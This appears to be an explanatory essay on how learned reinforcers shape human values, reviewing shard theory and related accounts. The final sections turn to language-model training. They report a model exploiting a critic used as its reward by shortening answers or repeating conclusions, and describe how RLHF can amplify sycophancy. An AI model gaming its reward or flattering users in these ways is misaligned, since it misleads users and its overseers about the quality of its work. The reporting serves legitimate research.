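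However approval gets its value, it makes independent values harder to identify in adults. A person may stay polite or hard-working long after their parents stopped rewarding it, but friends and colleagues still approve. Their occasional approval could be keeping the behaviour going, as with the monkeys that received morphine at the end of each session.

### Watching other people receive rewards

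People can learn what a signal predicts by watching someone else. A 1976 experiment by S. J. Arenson compared three groups of preschool children, 36 in all. Children in the first group put a stylus into a hole and got a green light together with a reward. Those in the second only watched children who did this. The control group had no experience with the light. In the test, the children could put the stylus into either of two holes, only one of which turned on the light.

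The children who had watched chose the hole with the light more often than the control children did. They also chose it more often than the children who had received the reward themselves, which is surprising if the light becomes rewarding by being paired with reward. Perhaps the watchers were more eager because they had not yet had a turn, or perhaps they were copying the children they had watched.

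Rigoli points out that nobody has run a devaluation test on learned reinforcers that people acquire by watching others, so the children may have turned on the light because they hoped to get the reward too.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, write that there is no evidence of this kind of learning in other species. However, *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* (2013) reports something very close. The monkeys may have learned only what each token could be exchanged for, but the same could be true of the children and the light.

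### Adopting the ends that others pursue

Rigoli proposes that people can also come to want something for its own sake without it ever being paired with reward. In *imitative incentive learning*, a person sees someone else pursuing something, infers that they want it, and comes to want it too. The other person does not have to get a reward, or even succeed.

Rigoli starts from Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, in which children watched an adult attack a doll. The adult was neither rewarded nor punished, yet the children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not watched. Two standard explanations of such imitation are that people copy movements automatically and that they copy to bond with someone or show that they belong. Rigoli argues that neither covers every case, because people sometimes imitate what a person was trying to achieve rather than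 the exact movements, and sometimes do so when there is nobody to bond with. In those cases, the imitator may have adopted the other person's goal.

The doll experiment is weak evidence for this proposal. The children may have learned from the adult that hitting the doll was possible and allowed, and then found it fun. They would then have learned a new way to get something they already enjoyed.

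Rigoli is candid about the problems with most of the other evidence:

- In a 2004 experiment on *goal contagion*, people read about someone trying to earn money and then pursued money more themselves. But this happened only in people who already cared about money, so reading the story seems to have activated an existing goal. Rigoli says that, if anything, this result counts against imitative incentive learning.
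- In a 2015 experiment, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, first for themselves and then on behalf of a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their choices had moved towards the partner's. The feedback may have worked like approval, which would make this ordinary reinforcement.
- In a study by Anis Najar and colleagues, people who saw a partner choose one of two images became more likely to choose it themselves, without seeing what the partner won. But both images could lead to money, so the observers may simply have concluded that the partner knew which one paid better.

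The best evidence comes from an experiment that Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek published in 2008. Children aged three to five earned a small plastic disc for each correct answer on a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then saw other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. Afterwards, the discs improved the first group's performance on a new task.

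Children often want a thing more when they can't have it, and later experiments controlled for this. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, three preschoolers sat next to a cup of string or toothpicks that they were not allowed to touch. The cup stood in front of an empty chair in one condition, and a second child was present in the other. The items became reinforcers only when the second child was present. Singer-Dudek and Chang likewise found that neutral items became reinforcers for all their participants only when their partner was another child.

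Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end, because the children had never received anything else with them. But the children may still have wanted the discs as a means to something else. Seeing other children collect discs gives a child good reason to suspect that they are useful, especially if the child has exchanged stickers or tokens before. A child may also want a disc in order to fit in with the others. The experiments show that watching others can make a neutral object worth working for, but not that children come to want the object as an end.

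### How the two routes might shape a culture

Rigoli and Lennon use both kinds of learning to explain why different societies have different values. A society's laws, economy and technology affect which behaviour leads to food, safety or pain. In medieval France, a serf who defied the local lord could expect punishment, so serfs would learn to value obedience from their own experience and from stories about others.

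The rewards people receive change with their circumstances. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, which made labour scarce and gave peasants more bargaining power. On Rigoli and Lennon's account, the peasants' new experiences led them to value freedom and autonomy, and they revolted often in the following decades.

Imitation usually slows such change. Just after circumstances change, most people still hold the old values, so anyone who copies the majority adopts them. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this happened in the English textile industry at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a few employers embraced innovation while many others kept to guild traditions. Imitation could also explain why a taboo survives for generations after it has stopped benefiting anyone.

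The account is a plausible sketch, and Rigoli and Lennon present much of it as speculation. The main difficulty is that the historical cases don't show whether people's behaviour changed because their ends changed or because their means did. Peasants who had always disliked serfdom might have revolted after the Black Death simply because they now had a better chance of winning. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same problem with a smaller example. Someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may have come to like it, or may just want to be admired.

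Imitation could also speed up change. People are more likely to copy those who have high status or resemble them. Rigoli and Lennon think a serf would probably have copied other serfs, because nobles seemed a different sort of person. In a society that regards its members as equals, people may copy the rich and famous. If the rich and famous change their values first, imitation will spread the new values.

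### Arbitrary goals that work as rewards

People can start treating something as a reward within seconds of being told that it is their goal. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) studied the drawbacks of this ability. University students had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, the screen first showed two abstract images, labelled as the goal and the non-goal, and a correct answer produced the goal image.

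Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first have to hold the goal image in *working memory*, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind at once. This leaves less room for learning the task. With practice, people may replace the images with a simple rule, such as "the goal images are purple", and keep it in long-term memory. Molinaro and Collins call this *reward function compression*. They ran or reanalysed six experiments, each with between 51 and 93 participants after exclusions:

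| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| A new pair of images on every trial, compared with points | 67% correct with images, 80% with points |
| The same pair throughout, compared with points | 77% correct with images, 80% with points |
| One, two, three or four pairs in a block | Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose |
| Whether one feature, such as colour, identified every goal image | Accuracy was higher when it did |
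| How often the same pair came back (25%, 50% or 75% of the time) | 64%, 61% and 66% correct, with no consistent benefit |
| Whether the labels stayed the same or swapped half the time | 62% correct when they stayed the same, 55% when they swapped |

Guessing would give 33%, so people learned even from images they had never seen before and would not see again. These images had not gained value by being paired with an established reward. Repetition alone did not make the images work better, though one might expect it to if each image slowly gained cached value. People did better when they had only one pair to remember, or a rule that covered all the pairs.

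Participants also had to press a key to "collect" each goal image. They tended to learn better in conditions where they did this faster, which fits the idea that recognising the goal had become easier and left more capacity for learning. But Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead have led to faster key presses, because people who have learned the task expect to succeed.

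Obedience explains most of the results, so they are weak evidence that an instruction can create a new end. The goal image, like a point, showed participants that they had pressed the right key. Someone who only wanted to do well, or to satisfy the researchers, would learn from the image without caring about it. Rigoli similarly argues that instructions in general may lead people to pursue an outcome only as a means to approval.

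Two findings suggest that participants did more than follow instructions. When the pair of images stayed the same throughout, they liked both about equally before the instructions, but by the end they rated the goal image 0.65 points higher on a liking scale from 1 to 5. Participants also learned less well when the labels were swapped, even though every trial showed the current labels, so they did not simply start afresh with each instruction.

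Neither finding shows that the image had become rewarding in itself. The goal image had accompanied success many times, so participants' liking for it could be ordinary learned reinforcement, with success as the original reward. It could also reflect what participants thought they were supposed to say. The swapped labels may just have confused them. A better test would be to tell participants that the task was over and neither image counted any more, then see whether they would still work to see the old goal image rather than the equally familiar non-goal image.

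### From concrete cues to abstract values

People cannot see generosity the way they can see a light, a disc or a fractal image. Sharing a sandwich, forgiving a debt and giving up an afternoon to help a neighbour have no sight or sound in common, so a cached value attached to one would not automatically spread to the others. Any theory that derives human values from learned reinforcement, such as shard theory, has to explain how people get from particular rewarded acts to a general value.

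Rigoli suggests that the brain looks for what the particular cases have in common. Suppose approval has taught someone to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The brain might infer that respect for tradition underlies all three, and the person might then pursue it in new situations. Rigoli stresses that this idea is speculative and untested.

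Reward function compression is a simple version of such a step, because people found the feature that the goal images shared without being told to look for one. But the experiment made this easy, since the images differed in only three ways, all visible, and each was labeled as a goal or not. Nobody labels the events of a childhood this way, and the feature that matters may not be visible.

A set of examples also fits more than one rule. The person in Rigoli's example could equally infer that what matters is pleasing their parents, fitting in with the neighbours, or being seen to do what others expect. These rules all predict the same approval except in unusual cases, such as a tradition that the parents dislike. A preference for simple rules might even favour the wrong one. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with what philosophers call *value capture*, in which people gradually shift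 from a richer value to a simple measure meant to represent it. A child rewarded for generous acts might come to care about how much they give rather than whether it helps.

Finding the right rule would still not be enough, because a person can recognise generous acts and not care about them, or perform them only because they expect thanks. Through generalisation, people could come to expect approval for new acts as easily as they come to value them. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see what people do when the generous act resembles nothing that earned them praise before and nobody will ever find out.

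Rigoli sees research on how values develop as a hint that acquired values can last. People largely form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults. These values last far longer than any cue has in an extinction experiment, but most adults also still live among people who share their values and approve when they act on them. People who move to a society that rewards different things are more informative cases. Rigoli cites a study of Ingrian Finns, who migrated from Russia to Finland, as a sign that values can change after such a move.

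## Theories that derive human values from learned reinforcement

A theory that derives values from reinforcement has to specify what a person acquires through learning, which could be a tendency to act in certain ways, an estimate of future reward, or a belief about what leads to what. For example, a thirsty toddler whose mother brings him apple juice comes to want juice, and later he cares about his mother even when there is no juice. Four recent theories explain this differently, and their arguments rely mostly on known facts about brains and behaviour rather than new experiments.

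### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who study how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, proposed *shard theory*, which holds that people's more complicated values grow out of simple reward circuits built by genes. They argue that genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on a hungry child's tongue, but cannot easily build one that rewards thoughts about the child's mother, because the concept "mother" forms during the child's life, at a location in the brain that genes cannot specify in advance.

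When a boy sips some juice, a reward circuit that responds to sugar fires, and his brain strengthens whatever computations led to the sip. At first this gives him only a reflex to reach for a juice pouch when he sees one. Later he has a rough model of the room and knows when there is a pouch behind him. If he happens to turn round, sees it and drinks, his brain also strengthens his tendency to turn round when he knows juice is there. Many such episodes leave him with what Pope and Turner call a *shard*, a collection of tendencies that steer him towards juice, each strongest in situations like those in which he learned it.

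Once the boy can plan, the shard makes him more likely to choose plans he expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner describe this as shards bidding for plans. Neuroscientists have described a similar competition in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate brain regions for fleeing, feeding and nesting send signals to its striatum, and the strongest signal determines what the fish does.

In actor-critic terms, the value is in the actor. The thoughts that preceded the sip were about juice and not about the sugar circuit, so the brain strengthened thoughts about juice. As an adult, the boy would therefore refuse an electrode that stimulated the circuit directly, because he would foresee drinking less juice. (Turner extends the point to artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*.)

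In Pope and Turner's theory, things that correlate with reward can easily become ends in themselves, since almost anything a person was thinking about on the way to a reward may become something they pursue. But pursuing something is not the same as finding it reinforcing, and Pope and Turner say they have not yet dealt with learned reinforcers.

The boy thinks of his mother before he gets juice, so he should learn to go to her when he wants some, but this is not the same as caring about her. To explain concern for others, Pope and Turner suggest that the brain may have another innate circuit, which responds to smiles. The boy's brain would then reinforce whatever makes his mother smile, and since making her happy reliably does that, he would come to pursue her happiness. The smile circuit is a guess, however, and this explanation depends heavily on it.

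The theory is better at explaining why values depend so much on the situation. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of those shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to people having mostly been rewarded for helping face to face. They also explain why someone might avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. If seeing sweets activates the tendency to buy them, the person's other values can lead them to stay out of the aisle so that the tendency isn't activated.

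These explanations cover things we already knew, and it is hard to say what the theory rules out. Pope and Turner give the made-up example that tall sunflowers make people timid. They say the theory correctly predicts that this is false, because nothing in people's past would have reinforced timidity near sunflowers. But it is easy to invent a suitable past, in which sunflowers grew in calm places where people let down their guard. Without a record of what was actually reinforced, the theory can fit almost anything. To their credit, Pope and Turner report a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their account of why people stick with failing projects, and Turner has said he does not know how the theory explains romantic jealousy.

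A specific value that developed without any relevant reinforcement would be evidence against shard theory. Some critics think genetic studies already provide such evidence, since about half of the variation in personality traits is heritable. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have wired mathematics into the brain. Genes may affect how people learn rather than what they value. This reply is fair, but it means twin studies cannot easily settle the question.

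The theory is also vague about how values fade. The boy's tendency to reach for juice came from past rewards, so it should persist for a while if juice starts to taste bad, much as rats kept working for a cue after experimenters had spoiled the food it predicted. How long the tendency lasts depends on the brain's learning rule, which Pope and Turner deliberately leave open.

### Values as the critic's estimates

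Seth Herd, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience, places values mainly in the critic. He argues that human preferences are estimates of future reward like those produced by temporal-difference learning. The boy's critic first learns to value the sight of the pouch, then the sound of his mother's footsteps, and eventually the thought that she is at home.

Herd's strongest claim is that the same process works for very abstract ideas, so that if someone values freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine. The neuroscientist Read Montague has similarly said that humans have a superpower, the ability to treat almost anything as a reward. Herd thinks this ability also helps people solve hard problems. For example, a programmer who has learned to value breaking a task into pieces gets a useful training signal long before the program works.

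On this account, values are learned reinforcers because a rise in the critic's estimate of future reward trains the actor. They are also predictions, so experience should correct them. If good things no longer followed when the boy's mother appeared, her value to him should fall. Something correlated with reward therefore becomes an end only in the sense that the boy can pursue it without thinking about what it leads to.

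Some evidence fits this account. Social approval and money both increase activity in the striatum, and dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to advance information about a drink, even though the information cannot get them more of it. But Herd acknowledges that the best data come from animals making short, simple predictions, and that there are no direct data on how the critic handles abstract ideas. The dopamine signal also adapts to recent experience, so it is not a fixed measure of what something is worth. Four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in one that has recently received ten.

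Heroin is a harder case because it would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people do not want it. One opponent of Herd's view concluded that the actor has learned to avoid the drug, and that someone who examined only the critic would get the person's values wrong. Herd replied that people deciding whether to try heroin can foresee withdrawal and a life of stealing to pay for it, and that the critic assigns very low values to those outcomes. This is plausible, but it means that the critic needs a model of the consequences. A person's values would then depend partly on what they believe and on which consequences come to mind.

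Herd's account would be hard to defend if people with a damaged critic kept their abstract values and continued to form new ones. Goal-tracking rats already give some reason to doubt it, because they learn that a lever predicts food without the dopamine response shifting to the lever.

### Could a critic reward daydreaming?

If the idea of juice is rewarding, the boy might spend the afternoon imagining juice instead of looking for some. Herd raised this problem himself and suggested that the critic could learn to tell imagination from a real plan. Rats can learn that a red light means food except when a blue light comes on with it. The critic might similarly learn that the idea of juice doesn't predict reward when it comes with the feeling of merely imagining.

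Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, daydreaming about a reward can lose its value. Suppose the thought of juice has a value of 10 for a boy. When he only imagines juice, none arrives, and the prediction error is at first −10. If he also gets real juice often enough to keep the thought of it at 10, these errors gradually give the feeling of imagining a value of −10. When he daydreams about juice, the two values then add up to zero.

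Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist who has published with Herd, doubted that this was realistic. He thought any flaw in such a system would quickly get out of control, much as heroin use does, unless basic survival needs strongly constrained the critic. Herd replied that real rewards always have more influence than imagined ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, and the brain can learn from this that the afternoon went badly.

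Temporal-difference learning also gives Herd's argument some support, because the negative error at the end of a daydream cancels the positive error at the start, as happens with a light that no longer brings food. But the positive error comes first and can strengthen the habit of starting to daydream. A learner with Herd's critic should therefore daydream somewhat, but less over time if no reward follows. People keep daydreaming all their lives, so either they never fully learn this or something else about daydreams is rewarding.

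### Innate reward and learned guesses

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks some thoughts are rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into two interacting systems. The *learning subsystem* learns during a person's life. The *steering subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that respond to things like sugar, warmth and pain.

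In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes describes a learning subsystem that estimates how good each thought or plan is, and a steering subsystem that usually uses that estimate. When the steering subsystem has direct evidence, such as sugar on the tongue, it overrides the estimate, and the learning subsystem adjusts its future estimates to match.

Suppose the boy decides to fetch juice from the kitchen. No sugar reaches his tongue while he is walking, so his innate circuits cannot evaluate the plan. His learned guess about the reward provides that evaluation instead and keeps him going. When he drinks, the sugar circuit confirms or corrects the guess. Because he had the idea of getting juice in mind throughout, his brain can connect the reward directly to that idea without working back through every step.

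If the steering subsystem accepts a guess, that guess could go on confirming itself. Byrnes therefore thinks innate circuits also intervene when nothing happens for a long time. His example comes from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem shut off a pointless alarm, which taught the learning subsystem to stop predicting danger. He admits this is speculation on top of speculation.

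The boy's love of juice therefore depends partly on a learned predictor and partly on the innate circuits that evaluate its prediction. This helps Byrnes explain why rats with a sudden need for salt were attracted to a lever they had hated. The lever still made them expect salt, but their innate circuits now responded to that expectation differently.

Byrnes does not think correlates of reward stay valuable for long by themselves, because innate rewards keep correcting the predictor throughout life. For example, a woman who has always loved jazz may play some while she is depressed and get no pleasure from it. She turns it off and learns not to play it in that mood.

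He thinks that when a value does last, some innate reward, often approval, is usually still supporting it. In *Reward Function Design*, he proposes that people get a little of this reward by imagining that someone they admire is impressed. The reward is much weaker than that of real approval, but he guesses that some people might get it 10,000 times a day. Someone saving for a car may enjoy saving because their friends would think well of it, long before they have the car.

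Byrnes argues that people do not learn that imagined approval is empty because learned predictions also feed into the innate circuits. In his example, if the innate circuit responded only to the sight of a large spider, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about a spider they cannot see. But if believing that a spider is nearby also triggers the circuit, the belief stays unpleasant. In the same way, the boy could be upset by the belief that his mother is sad even when she is in another room, so his concern for her would not have to come from juice.

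Byrnes's account is hard to test because imagined approval can explain almost any lasting value. A hermit may imagine that God approves, and a dissident whom everyone hates may imagine the approval of future generations. A test would require measuring how often people imagine approval without inferring it from the values they hold. If people who rarely imagine approval kept unrewarded values as firmly as everyone else, this would count against the account.

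Learned values can also affect which rewards a person experiences. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, even though the drugs would be rewarding. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Shard theorists give a similar example of someone who turns down a prestigious law school because they think it would make them more selfish. A value may therefore last partly because it keeps people away from experiences that would change it. Similarly, avoidance can continue after a danger has passed because it prevents the experiences that would show the danger is gone.

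### Rigoli's hierarchy of values

These three theories do little to explain how someone gets from particular rewarded acts to a purpose in life. In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) explains this with three levels of value. *Basic values* are experiences that are innately good or bad, including food, pain, protection and esteem. *Contextual values* are learned reinforcers that predict basic values in a particular setting. *Ultimate values* are general rules or goals that lead to good results across many settings.

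For the boy, sweetness and protection are basic values. Asking his mother for juice is a contextual value, because it works in the kitchen but not at nursery. Later he may work out that being good to his family brings affection, help and esteem nearly everywhere, and this could become an ultimate value.

Rigoli's own example is Alexander the Great, who chooses between a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each has a certain chance of leading to something rewarding in each of three places:

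| Place | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to be in each place equally often, conquest is rewarding 73% of the time on average, and philosophy and luxury 37% each. The model then calculates how likely he is to have each purpose if he gets a reward. If he had no preference to begin with, the probability is 0.5 for conquest and 0.25 for each of the others. He therefore adopts conquest as his ultimate value and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli sees this as a shortcut for making choices, like learned reinforcers.

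Strong cues can still tempt people away from their ultimate values. In the model, the sights and sounds of the palace make Alexander think more about the rewards there. With the numbers above, if he split the remaining weight equally between the other two places, he would switch to luxury once he gave the palace more than about 76% of the weight.

In the model, how hard people pursue a value is also separate from how happy it makes them. People pursue an ultimate value vigorously if it seems clearly better than the alternatives, but their mood depends on how much reward they expect from it. Someone who believes that the purpose of life is to suffer to atone for sins, and that the alternative is hell, may pursue this with great energy and still be miserable.

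In this theory, a value is stored in a network of beliefs about which rules lead to which rewards. Rigoli says that an ultimate value starts as a means to basic values and becomes an end once the brain has selected it. In the equations, however, it remains a means that the person rarely reconsiders. The brain selects conquest because it leads to reward, and would select something else if it ran the same calculation after conquest no longer led to reward. Rigoli even expects people's ultimate values to change when technology or society changes what is rewarding.

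Rigoli suggests that people are most open to new ultimate values when they are young or very uncertain. If so, people who move to a very different society as adults should keep their old values for much longer than people who move as children, even if both groups find that the old values no longer bring reward. Evidence that adults gave up their values just as quickly, or that people simply did whatever was most rewarding in each setting, would count against the theory.

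The model has other limits, some of which Rigoli acknowledges. It selects a single ultimate value, though most people seem to have several. It also groups all basic values into reward or punishment, so we cannot use it to determine whether the boy's devotion to his mother came from juice, comfort or esteem.

### The puzzle of reward

A question about what reward is underlies these disagreements. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that reward has two roles in reinforcement learning. The agent learns from reward, which produces the errors that update its values, and also tries to maximise it. In an ordinary program one number has both roles, but it is hard to find anything in people that does.

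Innate signals, such as the brain's response to sugar, are simple enough to drive learning. But if they are also what people ultimately want, then love and science are only ways to get more of them. The best possible life would then be spent pressing a button that produced the signals, which most people would regard as a sickness.

Reward could instead mean achieving the goals people have acquired, such as making their mother happy or proving a theorem. People can then value love for its own sake. But the boy was not born with the goal of making his mother happy. If he learned it, his learning must already have aimed at something, yet under this definition the goal itself is what learning aims at.

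In de Font-Reaulx's solution, reward signals drive learning, but the mind tries to maximise a hidden quantity called *basic value* (unrelated to Rigoli's basic values). The signals are evidence about this quantity, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is, and people see the distance rather than the light.

This explains why people refuse the button. Pressing it would produce evidence of value but no actual value, and someone who knows where the evidence came from can discount it, as they would an optical illusion. It also explains how people can acquire values without a new ultimate aim. The boy always aims at basic value, but he changes his mind about how much of it there is in juice or in his mother's happiness.

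De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing is simply an end or simply a means. An earlier post, *Two Notions of a Goal*, helps explain this by separating *target states*, the outcomes an agent pursues, from the *success metric* it uses to judge them. Eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value conveyed by the resulting reward signal is part of the metric. The boy can have his mother's happiness as a target state without treating her as a means to a pleasant signal. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, goes further and argues that an agent's values cannot all be found in the rewards it assigns to outcomes or the expected value of its actions.

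The solution does not work well when reward signals are systematically wrong. Suppose the basic value of a glass of juice is 2. If the signals vary but average 2, temporal-difference learning will settle on about 2. If the boy's love of sugar makes them average 10, it will settle on 10, and drinking more juice will not correct the error. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example, in which healthy eating matters but sugar provides the reward signal.

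The boy might correct his estimate if he gets a toothache, or if his mother tells him that juice is bad for his teeth. But this evidence matters to him only if he cares about his teeth, and on this theory he learned to care about them from other reward signals, such as pain. Reward signals can correct each other only if they are not all wrong in the same way.

A deeper problem is explaining what would make 2 the right answer. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that controls how motivated someone is, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes a person's estimates of it accurate. In De Font-Reaulx's example, a man called Kurt does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist, but if nothing makes his estimates accurate, it is unclear how a signal could mislead him. The best reply is probably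 that Kurt has his own beliefs about what counts as good evidence of holiness, and would reject a holiness button because of them. This would explain why people refuse the button, but it wouldn't show that they are right to refuse it.

The theory also describes an ideal learner better than a real one. Rats kept working for a cue after experimenters had spoiled the food it predicted, though an ideal learner should have lowered its estimate of the cue's value. Addicts can know that a drug is ruining their lives and still crave it. De Font-Reaulx could compare craving to an illusion that persists after someone has learned the truth, but people often act on cravings, whereas they do not usually try to straighten a stick that they know only looks bent in water.

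### Changing a value by thinking

People can change what they want without any new reward. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Critics of shard theory say it neglects such top-down influences. A student who decides to pay attention to a dull lecture, for example, does more than follow whichever habit the lecture hall activates.

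Shard theorists can reply that some shards are sophisticated enough to plan and reflect. Reading about the calories would activate a health shard, which then outweighs the donut shard. Shard theorists also describe moral reasoning as a search for a rule that satisfies several shards at once in the situations relevant to each. But Pope and Turner accept that their theory leaves out much of how people revise their values through moral philosophy, and some shard theorists admit that they cannot easily explain how people get better at learning from mistakes they made long ago.

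The two explanations of the donut example make different predictions. If a health shard merely outweighs the donut shard, the craving should return at full strength when the person is tired or distracted and forgets the calories. If reading the label lowered the value of the donut itself, the craving should stay weaker even then. Both probably happen, in which case some values would lie in habits formed by reinforcement and others would depend on the person's current beliefs.

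### Innate social motives

All four theories either require or allow an innate social reward to explain why the boy cares about his mother. Pope and Turner suggest an innate circuit that responds to smiles, Byrnes points to approval and sympathy, and Rigoli counts esteem and bonding among the basic values. Herd thinks social approval is probably innately rewarding but does not rule out that people learn to value it.

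O'Reilly thinks such motives play the main role. He favours the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that an innate drive to share experiences with others underlies most of the open-ended things people do. Chimpanzees seem to have much less of this drive. Herd replies that the difference could also come from attention, since people watch each other far more closely than monkeys do and so have more chances to learn about each other. O'Reilly also sees a danger in relying on approval, because members of a group can keep rewarding each other for the same beliefs, as in a cult, until those beliefs conflict badly enough with the need to survive.

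The best-known evidence about mothers supports O'Reilly. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk. If they had become attached to whatever accompanied food, they should have preferred the wire mother. Contact matters more than milk to infant monkeys at least, and the boy probably did not come to love his mother mainly because she brought him juice.

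A child with an innate liking for contact or smiles must still learn who his mother is, what makes her happy, and that he should visit her when she is old. The infant monkeys had to learn which object was soft, and they became attached to a particular piece of cloth, though monkeys did not evolve to love cloth.

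## Learned reward signals in artificial systems

People mostly acquire learned reinforcers without anyone planning it, but an engineer who trains a language model chooses which signals count as reward. The model writes an answer in *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the answer receives a score. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

Some scores involve no learned prediction. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution and pay 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *PaperGym* (2026) describes training on such *verifiable rewards* as the dominant method for reasoning. No program can check most advice or essays this way, so developers often train a network to predict how people would judge an answer and use its prediction as the reward. Learned predictions can enter training at several points:

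| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | The text so far | The reward still to be expected | To judge the policy's choices |
| Reward model | A prompt and a complete answer | A predicted human judgement | As the reward |
| Process reward model | The steps written so far | A score for the latest step | As a reward for each step |
| Majority vote | Several answers by the model itself | 1 for the most common answer, 0 for others | As the reward |
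| Learned intrinsic reward | The agent's situation or history | A bonus | As all or part of the reward |

Training keeps correcting a critic's predictions against the reward received, but the other signals serve as the reward, so an error in them lasts until something outside the policy's learning corrects it.

### Training without a critic

Early training on human feedback mostly used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which has a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model without one. R1's method, *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards:

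advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a language model writes four answers to a question and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A mistaken step in the correct answer therefore also gets 1.73, and a sound step in a wrong answer gets −0.58.

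GRPO therefore lacks the learned reinforcer of actor-critic training, in which a rise in expected reward strengthens an action before the reward arrives. But the rewards it compares can still come from a reward model.

Even PPO doesn't always have this kind of learned reinforcer. One of its settings controls how much it relies on the critic's later estimates. At one extreme, PPO waits for the final reward and uses the critic only to determine whether that reward was better than expected, as in REINFORCE with baseline.

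Critics may still be worth using for some tasks. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO usually caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, GRPO matched a version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic at about 256 answers per update. For longer command-line tasks, it needed about 2,000. Critics could become more attractive again as companies train models on longer tasks, where each attempt is expensive.

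### A critic's prediction used as the reward

A network that is harmless as a critic can become harmful when its output is used as the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a program to check its answers. Its critic learned to predict whether an answer would be correct. They then froze the critic, removed the checker and used the critic's score as the model's reward.

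Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. But it also gave lower scores to longer answers, even among equally correct answers to the same problem.

When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the model's answers became 73% shorter within 100 training steps, and its accuracy on separate problems fell by 17 percentage points. The average score rose far above the share of correct answers, as the model was collecting reward for short answers rather than correct ones.

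Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the effect of length. With the full correction, the model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, compared with a best of 25.0% for a model trained with the checker, but then fell to 16.2%. By then its answers were a third longer, and a typical one stated its conclusion 68 times.

Training became stable once the researchers also converted the corrected score into a pass or fail. Every answer above the threshold received a reward of 1, so the model gained nothing by pushing the score further above it. After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1% across four tests, compared with 41.8% with the checker. These results come from one small model on mathematics, but they show in a real system the difference between a signal that only predicts reward and one that also acts as a reward.

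### How length and agreement enter the reward

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. People choose the one they prefer, and training adjusts the scores to fit a standard formula:

chance of choosing answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and people choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices if agreement adds 0.41 to the score. Nobody decided to reward agreement, but any feature that helps predict people's choices can end up in the reward.

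Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises the learned reward but also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(b × score)

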